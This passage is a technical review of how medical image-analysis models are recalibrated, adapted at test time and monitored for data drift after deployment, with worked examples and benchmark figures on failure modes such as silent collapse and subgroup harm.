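When the prevalence of sepsis rose from 10% to 20%, each patient's correct odds were 2.25 times the model's estimate. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, turned this idea into a procedure for medical images. It leaves the network as it is and changes only how the software converts the network's raw output $\varphi(x)$ into probabilities:

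$$f(\varphi(x)) = \frac{\varphi(x)}{t} + b.$$

The number $t$ makes all predictions more or less confident, and $b$ makes some classes more likely than others. Developers fit both on labelled source data, after weighting each class by its prevalence at the new hospital divided by its prevalence in the source data. In the sepsis example, patients with sepsis would get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0.89, a ratio of 2.25.

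Godau and colleagues tested the procedure on 30 medical tasks, making one class up to ten times as common as another. When they weighted all errors equally, correction reduced the model's errors by 25% on average. Adjusting $t$ alone was not enough. The procedure still worked when the estimated prevalence was slightly wrong. Few researchers make such corrections. Of 53 studies that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibrating its model.

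The correction is valid only if the condition looks the same at both hospitals and the prevalence estimate is roughly right. The estimate can come from medical records or epidemiological research, but taking it from the model's own predictions is risky when the images have changed too. For example, before it collapsed, the tumour classifier classified only 15% of patches as tumour, when the true share was about half. If half of the source patches were tumour, using 15% as the new prevalence would have cut every patch's odds of tumour by 82% and made the model miss even more tumour patches. Godau and colleagues still consider it essential to test on real data from the new hospital.

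### Aligning scores with the source data

A new scanner can raise or lower a model's scores without changing which patients it ranks highest. The alert threshold is then in the wrong place. The mammography software update that tripled a breast-screening model's recalls may have been a case of this kind. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, correct it in three steps. The software records how the model's scores are distributed on the source data and on unlabelled cases from the new scanner. It fits a curve that maps one distribution onto the other, and then passes each new score through that curve:

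$$s' = F_s^{-1}(F_t(s)),$$

where $F_s(s)$ and $F_t(s)$ are the shares of source and new cases that score at or below $s$. For example, if a score of 0.7 is higher than 95% of scores on the new scanner, the software replaces it with the score that was higher than 95% of those on the source data, which might be 0.5.

In a test on breast-screening images from three unfamiliar scanners, this method raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651 on one scanner. The index barely changed on the other two (0.599 to 0.594, and 0.644 to 0.640), because the original threshold already worked about as well by this measure. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough, which a busy screening centre could collect within days. The software fits a separate curve for each scanner, so an update for one doesn't affect the others.

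Alignment can't improve how a model ranks patients, because it keeps them in the same order. It also makes the model flag about the same share of patients as it did on the source data, even if cancer is twice as common at the new centre. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that staff can look for other explanations.

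Control tissue could help separate changes in equipment from changes in patients. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses control tissue on the same slide as the patient's sample to estimate how a scanner alters the features. The calibration brought features from different scanners 16.3% to 38.5% closer together. These percentages measure the distance between features, and diagnosis could improve by less.

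### What adaptation gains in medical imaging

The broadest comparison is MedSeg-TTA, a benchmark that Yu, Jiang and colleagues presented in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (December 2025). They trained one type of network to outline organs, tumours and other structures in seven kinds of image, then tested it on images from other institutions, with and without each of twenty adaptation methods. The main measure was the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much the model's outline overlaps with an expert's.

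| Task | Unadapted | Tent | Best method | Methods that beat the unadapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI (mean of three regions) | 0.594 | 0.648 | 0.668 | 18 of 20 |
| Liver, CT | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 20 of 20 |
| Eye, fundus photographs | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 16 of 20 |
| Thyroid nodule, ultrasound | 0.481 | 0.555 | 0.833 | 19 of 20 |
| Bowel tissue, pathology slides | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.871 | 6 of 20 |
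| Melanoma, skin photographs | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.926 | 9 of 20 |
| Lungs, chest X-ray | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.966 | 18 of 20 |

Adaptation usually helped, most of all where the unadapted model did badly. But the adapted model scored lower than the unadapted one in 34 of the 140 combinations of method and task, 25 of them involving pathology or skin images. Most methods made the outlines on pathology slides worse, even though differences in staining are a standard reason given for adapting models.

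The overall scores also hide some losses. Tent improved the Dice score on liver scans, but its boundary error, a measure of how far the outline is from the expert's, rose from 13.9 to 23.1. A surgeon planning an operation might prefer the unadapted outline. In the brain scans, 14 of the 20 methods did worse than the unadapted model at outlining the whole tumour, although most had a better average across the three regions. Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods focused on the tumour's core and left out the swelling around it, where the edges are blurred.

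SFDA-FSM, which alters the broad brightness and colour patterns of each new image to resemble those of the source data, had the best Dice score in five of the seven tasks. On ultrasound, it scored a surprisingly high 0.833 at the new institution, whereas the original model scored only 0.722 on held-out images from its own source data. Some test sets were also small, with 20 patients for CT and 60 for MRI, so the rankings could change with more data.

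The researchers needed expert outlines to compare the methods, so a hospital with only unlabelled images could not have identified the best one. The same problem applies to settings such as the size of each update, because they strongly affect the results and developers normally choose them using labelled cases.

A method that improves a model moved from one hospital to another may worsen a model moved in the opposite direction. In *Topology-Inspired Backward-Free Framework for Test-Time Adaptation in Medical Detection*, Pu, Lv and colleagues tested models that locate structures in ultrasound images of the fetal heart at two medical centres. Tent raised the detection score from 64.3 to 83.5 out of 100 when they moved a model from the second centre to the first, but lowered it from 57.2 to 46.7 when they moved a model from the first to the second.

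## How self-updating fails without visible signs

When the tumour classifier moved from its original hospital to two others, adaptation improved its performance at one and ruined it at the other. Nielen and colleagues trace the difference to the classifier's state before it adapted.

### From a skewed start to a single answer

On slides from the original hospital, the features of tumour and normal patches form separate clusters on either side of the classifier's boundary. A new stain or scanner can move the clusters but not the boundary. If the tumour cluster drifts across the boundary and merges with the normal one, the classifier calls too many patches normal. Nielen and colleagues call this skew "prediction bias".

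Entropy minimisation then makes the skew worse. Each update tightens the merged group, including its tumour patches, moves it further from the boundary, and draws in nearby uncertain patches. The next update therefore starts from a more skewed position.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True share of tumour patches | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| Called tumour before adaptation | 37.2% | 15.0% |
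| Called tumour after adaptation | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| Tumour patches on the wrong side before adaptation | At least 26% | At least 70% |

The last row is calculated from the other figures. Even if every tumour call at hospital 5 was correct, the classifier found at most 15.0 of every 50.4 tumour patches. Most tumour patches there were already on the wrong side of the boundary, so tightening the clusters made the mistakes permanent. At hospital 4, most were still on the correct side, so tightening pulled misclassified ones back.

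Data from two hospitals isn't enough to establish how much skew a classifier can tolerate. Without labels, a hospital also can't tell whether it is seeing skew or a real difference in its patients.

The same thing happens with everyday photographs. Nielen and colleagues used photographs with artificial fog to test a model that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Only 0.2% of the photographs showed a geyser, but the model labelled 25.5% of all the photographs "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards, probably because fog looks like steam.

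Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*, prove that collapse is inevitable in a simplified case. A model labels each pixel of an image as object or background. Object pixels start with log-odds of $+a$ and background pixels with $-a$, where $a$ is at most about 0.77, so the predicted probability that a pixel is object starts between 32% and 68%. Each update adds the same number to every pixel's log-odds. If the background has even one more pixel than the object, entropy minimisation lowers the log-odds without limit, and the model labels the whole image as background. A smaller step size only delays this.

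Real updates don't move every pixel equally, and Wang and colleagues note that imbalance alone doesn't guarantee collapse. But they did find collapse on photographs of skin lesions, where healthy skin usually fills most of the image. One entropy-based method reached a Dice score of 0.006, so its outlines barely overlapped the lesions. A different method lowered the score from 0.486 to 0.427. The test restored the original model before each image, so these failures developed within a single photograph.

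### Averages that hide failed hospitals

Nielen and colleagues tested all 20 possible moves of a classifier from one hospital to another among five hospitals. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Tent, the standard form of entropy minimisation, raised the mean from 87.4% to 87.9%. But it fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the moves, and large gains on others offset these losses in the mean. For example, four moves at 50% and sixteen at 97.4% would also average 87.9%. The mean therefore doesn't show how badly the classifier could perform at any one hospital.

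The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, fell from 0.970 to 0.939 over the same moves. Balanced accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, but the AUC drops when Tent pushes wrong answers towards the extremes, where they rank above or below correct ones. A vendor could therefore report a small gain in balanced accuracy or a small loss in AUC from the same experiment, and neither figure would reveal the collapses.

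Averaging accuracy over time can also hide a failure. If a model classifies 10,000 patches with 95% accuracy and then falls to 50% on the next 1,000, its running accuracy is still 91%. Nielen and colleagues avoided this by setting aside a fifth of each new hospital's images and testing the model on them after it had finished adapting. Many other studies instead score each batch as it arrives.

Adaptation can also do harm when the shift is mild. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three adaptation methods on small photographs under 75 combinations of fault and severity. Accuracy rose by 26 to 28 percentage points on noisy images, but each method did worse than the unadapted model in six or seven of the 75. Most of these involved simulated weather, which had reduced the original model's accuracy comparatively little. If a hospital's model already works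 well, adaptation can improve it only a little and can make it less accurate.

### Why staff may not notice

After an adapting model collapses, it still returns an answer for every patient, with higher confidence than before. Its accuracy may also be higher. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people in a screening programme have a disease. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity classifies 9,495 people correctly, or 95%. If it collapses and classifies everyone as healthy, it misses all 100 cases but is correct for 9,900 people, or 99%.

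Staff would probably notice if the model stopped flagging anyone, but a partial failure is harder to spot. If the model's sensitivity fell to 45% and its false alarms stayed the same, it would miss half the patients it used to find, but the number of flags would drop only from 585 to 540 per 10,000 people. An ordinary change in the mix of patients could cause the same drop.

Many radiologists and pathologists check a model with heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that influenced its answer. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heatmaps reveal a bad adaptation. The study compared 17 settings, including one without adaptation, in 2,958 runs on tissue images. In 54 runs, the AUC changed by less than 0.02 while the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy,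 rose by more than 0.05.

Two methods, LAME and T3A, accounted for 51 of the 54 failures. Both change only how the software turns features into answers, not the network itself, so the heatmaps stayed the same. LAME failed in this way in 18% of its runs and T3A in 11%. T3A, a prototype method, lowered the AUC by 0.134 on average. CoTTA changed the heatmaps more consistently than any other method but left the average AUC almost unchanged. Whether a heatmap changes therefore gives little indication of whether the model's performance has changed.

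The model's parameters don't give an early warning either. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) found that entropy minimisation makes the parameters grow steadily larger, but that they start growing rapidly only after accuracy has collapsed. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) also describes these failures as often silent and proposes statistical tests to detect them.

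### Small and one-sided batches

Many methods assume that each batch is a representative sample of the hospital's cases. Clinical batches rarely are, because patches from the same slide arrive together and a clinic may see patients with one condition all morning.

Recomputing normalisation statistics can fail on such a batch even if the scanner and stain haven't changed. In balanced source data, the feature that averages 8 in tumour patches and 2 in normal ones has a mean of 5, which is also the decision boundary. If a batch contains only tumour patches, its mean is 8, and the software subtracts 3 from every value to restore the usual mean, as it would to correct for a change of equipment. A tumour patch with a value of 7 then drops to 4, so the model calls it normal.

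*Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) measured the effect on a seven-class image dataset. Recomputing the statistics gave more than 80% accuracy on average in the main tests, but only about 37% when the images arrived sorted by class. Batches of eight were also unreliable. The study's own method adapts the model once on a few cases and then freezes it, so later batches don't affect the model, but it can't adapt to later changes either.

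Another option is to adapt only part of the network. According to *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), a changed mix of classes affects the later layers most, and some features respond mainly to one class. Its method does not adapt the features most sensitive to the class mix. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) instead adds a component that adjusts the model to the estimated mix. Developers have to train this component before deployment, and skewed batch statistics remain a problem even with it.

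Safeguards can also fail on unusual batches. Nielen and colleagues tested ROID, which keeps blending the adapted model with the original one. It raised balanced accuracy on the breast tissue to 94.8%, but on corrupted photographs that arrived one at a time, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The unadapted model scored 31.4%. Because every update depends on the incoming cases, someone who can submit images to an adapting model could choose ones that make it fail.

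### Errors that build up over long streams

A hospital would run an adapting model for months or years, but most experiments end within a few thousand batches. Press and colleagues built a much longer test of 7.5 million images, in which the faults in the photographs gradually change from one kind to another. They compared the results with those from an older test of 750,000 images that is about equally hard for an unadapted model.

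| Method | Accuracy, 750,000 images | Accuracy, 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| ETA (entropy minimisation with filtering) | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for changing too much) | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb (ETA with regular resets) | 46.5% | 38.9% |

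ETA looks like one of the best methods on the shorter test but ends up far below the unadapted model on the longer one. Recomputing the statistics is less accurate at first, but its accuracy holds up because the software carries no errors from one batch to the next. EATA's penalty prevented collapse here, but not with every type of network. With a vision transformer, a newer design, EATA scored 38.5% on the long test, compared with 42.0% for no adaptation.

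RDumb returns the model to its original parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. This works because the model adapts quickly and degrades slowly, so a reset lowers accuracy only briefly. In a separate test, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then declined gradually.

These intervals may not suit a hospital. A radiology department that reads 200 scans a day would need about two months to reach 12,500 and almost a year to reach the first reset at 64,000. A pathology laboratory could process as many patches in a day, since a slide can contain thousands. Press and colleagues also used labelled images to choose the interval. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions change sharply in confidence or in their mix of classes. This raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points over fixed resets in nine runs of a million photographs each. A real change in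 a hospital's patients could trigger the same reset.

An averaged teacher slows the build-up of errors but doesn't stop it. After $n$ batches, the original parameters make up a share $\alpha^n$ of the teacher, and the rest comes from past students. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.999, the share is 37% after 1,000 batches and under 1% after 5,000. The teacher therefore carries the mistakes of past students into the training of later ones.

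*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tested this by removing CoTTA's other safeguards and running a sequence of corrupted photographs 20 times in a row. With an averaged teacher, accuracy was 27.3% for a single pass but averaged 7.9% over the 20, well below the unadapted model's 18.0%. With the teacher's parameters frozen, the figures were 28.8% and 31.3%. A frozen teacher can't pick up the student's errors, but it keeps passing on its own. If it starts with a strong skew, as the tumour classifier did at hospital 5, the student learns from skewed answers.

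The value of a teacher that changes very slowly depends on how long the model runs. With such a teacher ($\alpha$ = 0.9999), CoTTA did better than with a frozen one over 20 repeats but much worse over 100. A developer who tested only the first 20 would have chosen the slowly changing teacher, which was the worse option for longer use.

### Forgetting earlier conditions

A model can adapt well to new conditions and lose its accuracy on old ones. Suppose a laboratory changes its stain, and a last-layer method moves the tumour boundary from 5 to 3.5. If the laboratory later goes back to the old stain, the model will classify a normal patch with a value of 4 as tumour. These false alarms will continue until the model readapts, and if the two stains alternate, it may never settle. Staff have little reason to check for this, since the model handled the old stain well for years.

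The 20-repeat experiment gives some evidence of the problem. Every pass used the same photographs, so harder images can't explain the fall in accuracy. The model got worse at conditions it had already seen, although the experiment doesn't separate forgetting from a general build-up of errors.

EATA's penalty is meant to limit forgetting by discouraging changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original task. Resets also restore old skills, but they erase useful adaptation. A hospital that knows which scanner or stain produced each image can more simply keep a separate set of adjustments for each one, as the score-alignment software for mammography does. That doesn't help with gradual, unrecorded changes.

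### Harm to one disease or one group of patients

Adaptation can improve a model overall while making it worse at detecting a particular disease. In *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) moved models between four collections of chest X-rays and measured the AUC for up to six findings. One was pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can be an emergency.

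| Model trained on NIH X-rays, used on CheXpert X-rays | Mean AUC, six findings | AUC for pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.760 | 0.712 |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics | 0.762 | 0.567 |
| Tent | 0.774 | 0.655 |
| Jeong and colleagues' method | 0.779 | 0.661 |

Recomputing the statistics barely changed the mean but left the model little better than chance at ranking patients by their risk of pneumothorax. Jeong and colleagues report that existing methods often cause such drops on rare conditions, where the updates can reinforce unreliable predictions. Tent lowered the mean in three of the six moves they tested, once from 0.646 to 0.540.

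Their own method gives less weight to X-rays with an unusual combination of predicted findings, because it assumes these predictions are more likely to be wrong. Its mean was higher than the unadapted model's in all six moves, but it still lost 0.051 on pneumothorax in the move shown here. The weighting also means that patients who really have an unusual combination of diseases have less influence on how the model adapts.

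Accuracy can fall for some groups of patients in the same way. If it rises by 2 percentage points for 90% of patients and falls by 12 points for the other 10%, the average goes up by 0.6 points. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro, 2026) compared three ways of fitting a general X-ray network to specific diagnoses, and examined the results by race, sex and imaging view. The more elaborate methods could be more accurate, but their effect on the gaps between groups varied from task to task. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must measure fairness directly for each task. This is indirect evidence about test-time adaptation, because their models learned from labelled X-rays. A model that adapts without labels may be just as unpredictable, and a hospital would need labelled cases from every group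 to find out.

### Filtering uncertain cases and seeking flat minima

Many methods try to stabilise entropy minimisation by skipping cases with uncertain predictions. The paper that introduced SAR, one of the best known of these methods, attributed the instability to a few cases that cause very large updates. Nielen and colleagues tested this explanation by ranking images by the size of the first update each would cause, then adapting models on different parts of the ranking. The results were about the same whichever part they used. Models that collapsed did so even without the images that caused the largest updates, so they argue that large updates are a symptom of collapse.

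Filtering out uncertain cases may work because they lie near the boundary, where many have recently crossed to the wrong side. Leaving them out opens a gap between the merged clusters, which could then separate. But filtering wastes data, which matters when a hospital has few cases, and it doesn't remove cases that the model classifies confidently but wrongly. If a new stain has moved most tumour patches deep into the normal side, they will pass the filter.

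SAR also looks for a flat minimum, a setting of the parameters at which small changes have little effect on the entropy, so that one misleading batch should do less damage. On corrupted photographs, SAR raised the accuracy of a standard network from 31.4% to 36.7%. On three of the four medical datasets, its balanced accuracy matched the unadapted model's to one decimal place with both types of network tested. SAR was apparently stable on those datasets because it changed the model very little.

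DeYO adds a second filter. It scrambles the shapes in an image and keeps the case only if the scrambling changes the prediction enough, which suggests the model relied on shape. DeYO reached 92.7% on the breast tissue, but on tumours from four other organs it lowered balanced accuracy from 86.6% to 76.1%.

### Reweighting the classes

Nielen and colleagues' own remedy, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), gives every predicted class the same total influence on the updates. If $\hat{P}_k$ is the recent share of cases that the model assigns to class $k$, and there are $K$ classes, each of those cases gets a weight of

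$$w_k = \frac{1}{K\hat{P}_k}.$$

The classifier called 15% of patches at hospital 5 tumour, so each of these would start with a weight of 3.33 and each of the others with 0.59. This gives the two groups equal total weight, which stops the larger one from dominating. DSBR raised mean balanced accuracy on the breast tissue from 87.4% to 96.5%, and none of the 20 moves collapsed. Gains elsewhere were smaller. Mean balanced accuracy on mammograms rose from 59.4% to 62.7%, which is still poor, and one of the two networks got slightly worse on brain scans.

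DSBR suits the breast tissue data because about half of the patches are tumour. In screening, perhaps 1% of people have the disease. DSBR balances the influence of the classes, not the number of predictions, so it doesn't force the model to flag half of the people screened. But the balancing still has an effect, as a simplified calculation can show.

The screening model flags 585 of 10,000 people, 90 of whom are ill and 495 healthy. Each flagged person gets a weight of 8.5 and each cleared person 0.53. False alarms make up 85% of the flags, so they receive 42% of the total weight, compared with 5% under ordinary entropy minimisation.

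Now suppose the model scores flagged people at about 0.8 and nearly everyone else at about 0.01, and an update can only add the same amount to everyone's log-odds. By the entropy gradient, a flagged person pulls the scores up with a force of 0.222 and a cleared person pulls them down with a force of 0.045. The average pull is

$$\text{unweighted: } 0.0585 \times 0.222 - 0.9415 \times 0.045 \approx -0.03,$$

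$$\text{reweighted: } 0.5 \times 0.222 - 0.5 \times 0.045 \approx +0.09.$$

Ordinary entropy minimisation lowers every score and moves the model towards calling everyone healthy. DSBR's reweighting instead skews a previously unskewed model the other way, raising every score until the two groups influence the update equally. By then the log-odds have risen by about 1.6, and the model flags anyone whose original score was above 17%. If 300 healthy people had original scores between 17% and 50%, false alarms would rise from 495 to about 795.

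A real network has many more adjustable parameters and might separate the groups better, so this calculation indicates the direction of the pressure, not its size. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that DSBR's estimate of the class shares can deteriorate when the classes are unbalanced. In their test with photographs sorted by class, a vision transformer reached 42.2% accuracy with DSBR's standard setting, compared with 53.0% with Tent and 39.8% without adaptation. Averaging the class shares over more batches raised DSBR's accuracy to 56.2%.

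Wang and colleagues also balance the classes, but replace entropy with pseudo-labels from the most confident 20% of pixels in each predicted class. Pseudo-labels can still correct a pixel that is confidently wrong, whereas the entropy gradient for such a pixel is close to zero. However, a class to which the model no longer assigns any pixels has no pseudo-labels and contributes nothing to the update. The method can therefore help prevent a collapse, but it has no labels for reversing a complete one.

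## Detecting changes in inputs and outputs

A hospital without labels can check whether its recent patients resemble those in the source data. Monitoring software compares a reference set from the source data with a window of recent cases, such as those from the past 30 days. A statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same population. Researchers usually set the alarm at a p-value below 0.05, so about one test in 20 raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. A monitor that ran every day would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

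A genuine alarm means that the cases have changed. Whether the model has become less accurate is a separate question.

### Metadata, image features and model scores

The simplest monitors check the metadata stored with each image, such as the patient's age and sex, the scanner's manufacturer and the exposure settings. A chi-squared test compares observed and expected counts for categories such as sex. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a numerical variable such as age. If 40% of source patients and 55% of recent patients are under 50, for example, the gap at age 50 is 15 percentage points.

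When a metadata check raises an alarm, staff can see immediately what has changed. But Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that these checks cover only information the hospital records and can't detect a change in prevalence.

Other monitors examine the images themselves. They use an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of features, and measure how far apart the two groups are. A common measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $\kappa$, a function that rates the similarity of two images from nearly 0 for very different features to 1 for identical ones. If both groups come from the same population, an image should be as similar, on average, to images in the other group as to images in its own. MMD measures how far this fails to hold:

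$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(z_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(z'_i, z'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(z_i, z'_j).$$

Here $z_i$ stands for the features of the $m$ source images and $z'_j$ for those of the $n$ new ones. The formula adds together the average similarities within the two groups and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the averages are 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. If all three are 0.6, the result is zero. Given enough images, MMD can also detect changes that leave the mean of every feature the same, as when a scanner makes some images brighter and others darker.

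To decide whether a distance is large enough to count as a shift, the software pools the two groups, randomly splits the pool many times and recalculates the distance for each split. If 9 of 999 random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01.

A third type of monitor, black box shift detection, compares the distributions of the model's output scores. It works even if the vendor doesn't let the hospital see inside the model. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* proposes comparing histograms in a similar way, because confirmed diagnoses arrive too late for ordinary quality-control charts.

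Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) explain in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* that looking for unusual individual images can miss a change in the mix of patients. If a model starts to serve mainly one group of its original patients, every image may still look ordinary. The change can matter a great deal because a model may perform worse for some groups than for others. The sensitivity of the model they trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

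Koch and colleagues compared three detectors on 130,486 retinal images. The best was a classifier trained to tell source images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two groups differ. With 500 images from each group for training and 500 for testing, it detected every shift towards lower image quality or towards patients with other eye diseases. A shift to women only was much harder to detect. Even with 30,000 training images from each group, the classifier missed about a fifth of these shifts. This approach is also awkward for continuous monitoring because it requires training a new classifier for each window.

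### Combining the measures in one index

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, combined metadata, image features and output scores in a single index for chest X-rays, so that staff wouldn't have to follow dozens of separate measures. If $\psi_i$ is how much recent cases differ from the reference set on measure $i$, the index is

$$\text{MMC} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{\psi_i - \zeta_i}{\eta_i}.$$

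The values $\zeta_i$ and $\eta_i$ are the measure's usual mean and standard deviation, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The signs are set so that a lower index means more drift.

Each measure's weight in the index depends on how closely that measure followed the model's AUC on labelled validation data supplemented with deliberately difficult cases. The index therefore needs labels before deployment but not during use. With equal weights, it barely distinguished a large loss of accuracy from a small one.

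Soin and colleagues tested the index on a model built for frontal X-rays. When they added side views, the AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the index fell to about −4. With side views alone, the AUC was about 0.75 and the index about −8. But when they added children's X-rays, the index fell much further than the model's accuracy did. They considered that alarm appropriate, since regulators don't usually clear such models for children. Because of this mismatch, staff can't convert a value of the index into a loss of accuracy.

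### Drift in hospital records

Soin and colleagues created their shifts artificially. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19, in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024). Using 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, they followed a classifier for 14 findings and repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones. The classifier's average AUC stayed fairly stable through the first wave, but a monitor that applied MMD to image features and output scores together detected the start of the wave and later its end, though with a delay.

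The stable AUC isn't evidence that the classifier was safe for patients with COVID-19. The disease wasn't one of the 14 findings, so the AUC didn't measure whether the classifier recognised it. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so a new disease can also affect the labels by changing how radiologists write.

Average performance measures also hid larger changes in results for individual findings when Kore and colleagues varied the share of patients from each hospital. The averages moved by less than 3%.

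They also warn that a hospital can miss a fall in accuracy if it always labels the same mix of patients. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women. If staff check 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, they will find that about 9% are wrong. If women later make up 90% of the patients with alerts, the true figure rises to about 19%, but the monthly check still gives 9%. Staff could use a drift monitor to detect the change in patients and then adjust the sample.

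The monitor was far more sensitive to some patient groups than to others. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected the change when researchers replaced 5% of the recent images with images of patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%. For men, they had to replace 40%, and with only 500 images the monitor never detected the change. A department that takes 200 X-rays a day would need 20 days to collect 4,000 images.

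Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used patient records instead of images, covering 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They compared several detectors on artificial shifts and chose one that applies MMD to the model's output scores.

| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
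|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and a larger one for younger groups |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care centres | Yes |
| Moving the model from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Moving the model from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Number of BNP or D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Patients' sex | No |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
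| COVID-19, pandemic period as a whole | No |
| COVID-19, 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

Doctors use BNP to look for heart failure, D-dimer for blood clots and troponin for heart damage. The changes in BNP and D-dimer testing lowered the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases by 0.12. The new troponin test may have made little difference to the model, since a detector that uses only output scores responds only when those scores change. The two COVID-19 results show how a long window can dilute a brief shift. Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model on labelled cases.

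### Identifying the kind of shift

An alarm is more useful if staff know what kind of shift caused it, because correcting for a change in prevalence can make a model worse if the real cause is a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues resampled chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to create known kinds of shift, and found that which detector works depends on the kind. Output tests were best at detecting changes in prevalence, while feature tests detected fewer than half. For changes of mammography scanner, output tests detected only 25% with 250 examinations, and most feature tests detected at least 80%.

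The choice of encoder also mattered. Encoders trained without labels worked best, even if they were trained only on everyday photographs. The diagnostic model's own encoder was worse at detecting subtle changes, probably because it had learned to keep only the information relevant to its task.

Roschewitz and colleagues used these differences to identify the cause of a shift. Their software:

1. tests both features and output scores, and continues if it finds a shift;
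2. estimates the new prevalence from the model's output scores;
3. resamples the labelled source cases to match that prevalence;
4. compares the features again, and reports a prevalence shift if the difference has gone;
5. otherwise reports a covariate shift, and adds a prevalence shift if the resampling removed a difference in output scores.

With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and, on average, 89% of changes in equipment or image source. For mammograms, the 89% figure is based on 250 examinations of four images each. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 85% of mixed shifts.

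The prevalence estimate is a weak point because it comes from the model being monitored. For the tumour classifier at hospital 5, it would probably have been far too low. Resampling the source cases to match that estimate could then have removed the difference in output scores, leading the software to report a fall in prevalence that never happened. Many of the scanner changes in the mammography tests barely affected the output scores, so they are a poor test of this situation. The method also has no category for concept shift.

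### Drift without harm

A model's output can stay the same even when its inputs change a lot. For example, if the final layer subtracts one feature from another and a new scanner raises both by 3, the output doesn't change.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, 2026) tested feature and output monitors on two chest X-ray classifiers. They changed the features only in directions that the final layer ignores, which left all 18 outputs the same apart from rounding error. A feature monitor using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) raised an alarm in all six tests, while an output monitor raised none. The feature monitor correctly detected a change, but that change couldn't affect any diagnosis.

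They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. They measured harm by the increase in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The shift in the model's average probabilities predicted this increase best, with less than half the error of always guessing the average increase. Neither feature measure did better than that guess.

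The result was reversed for losses of AUC. The MMD-based feature measure had an error 43% smaller than guessing, while the shift in average probabilities had an error 63% larger. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it wants to detect before it chooses a monitor. The evidence is limited because the image changes were artificial and the two classifiers had AUCs of only 0.73 and 0.71.

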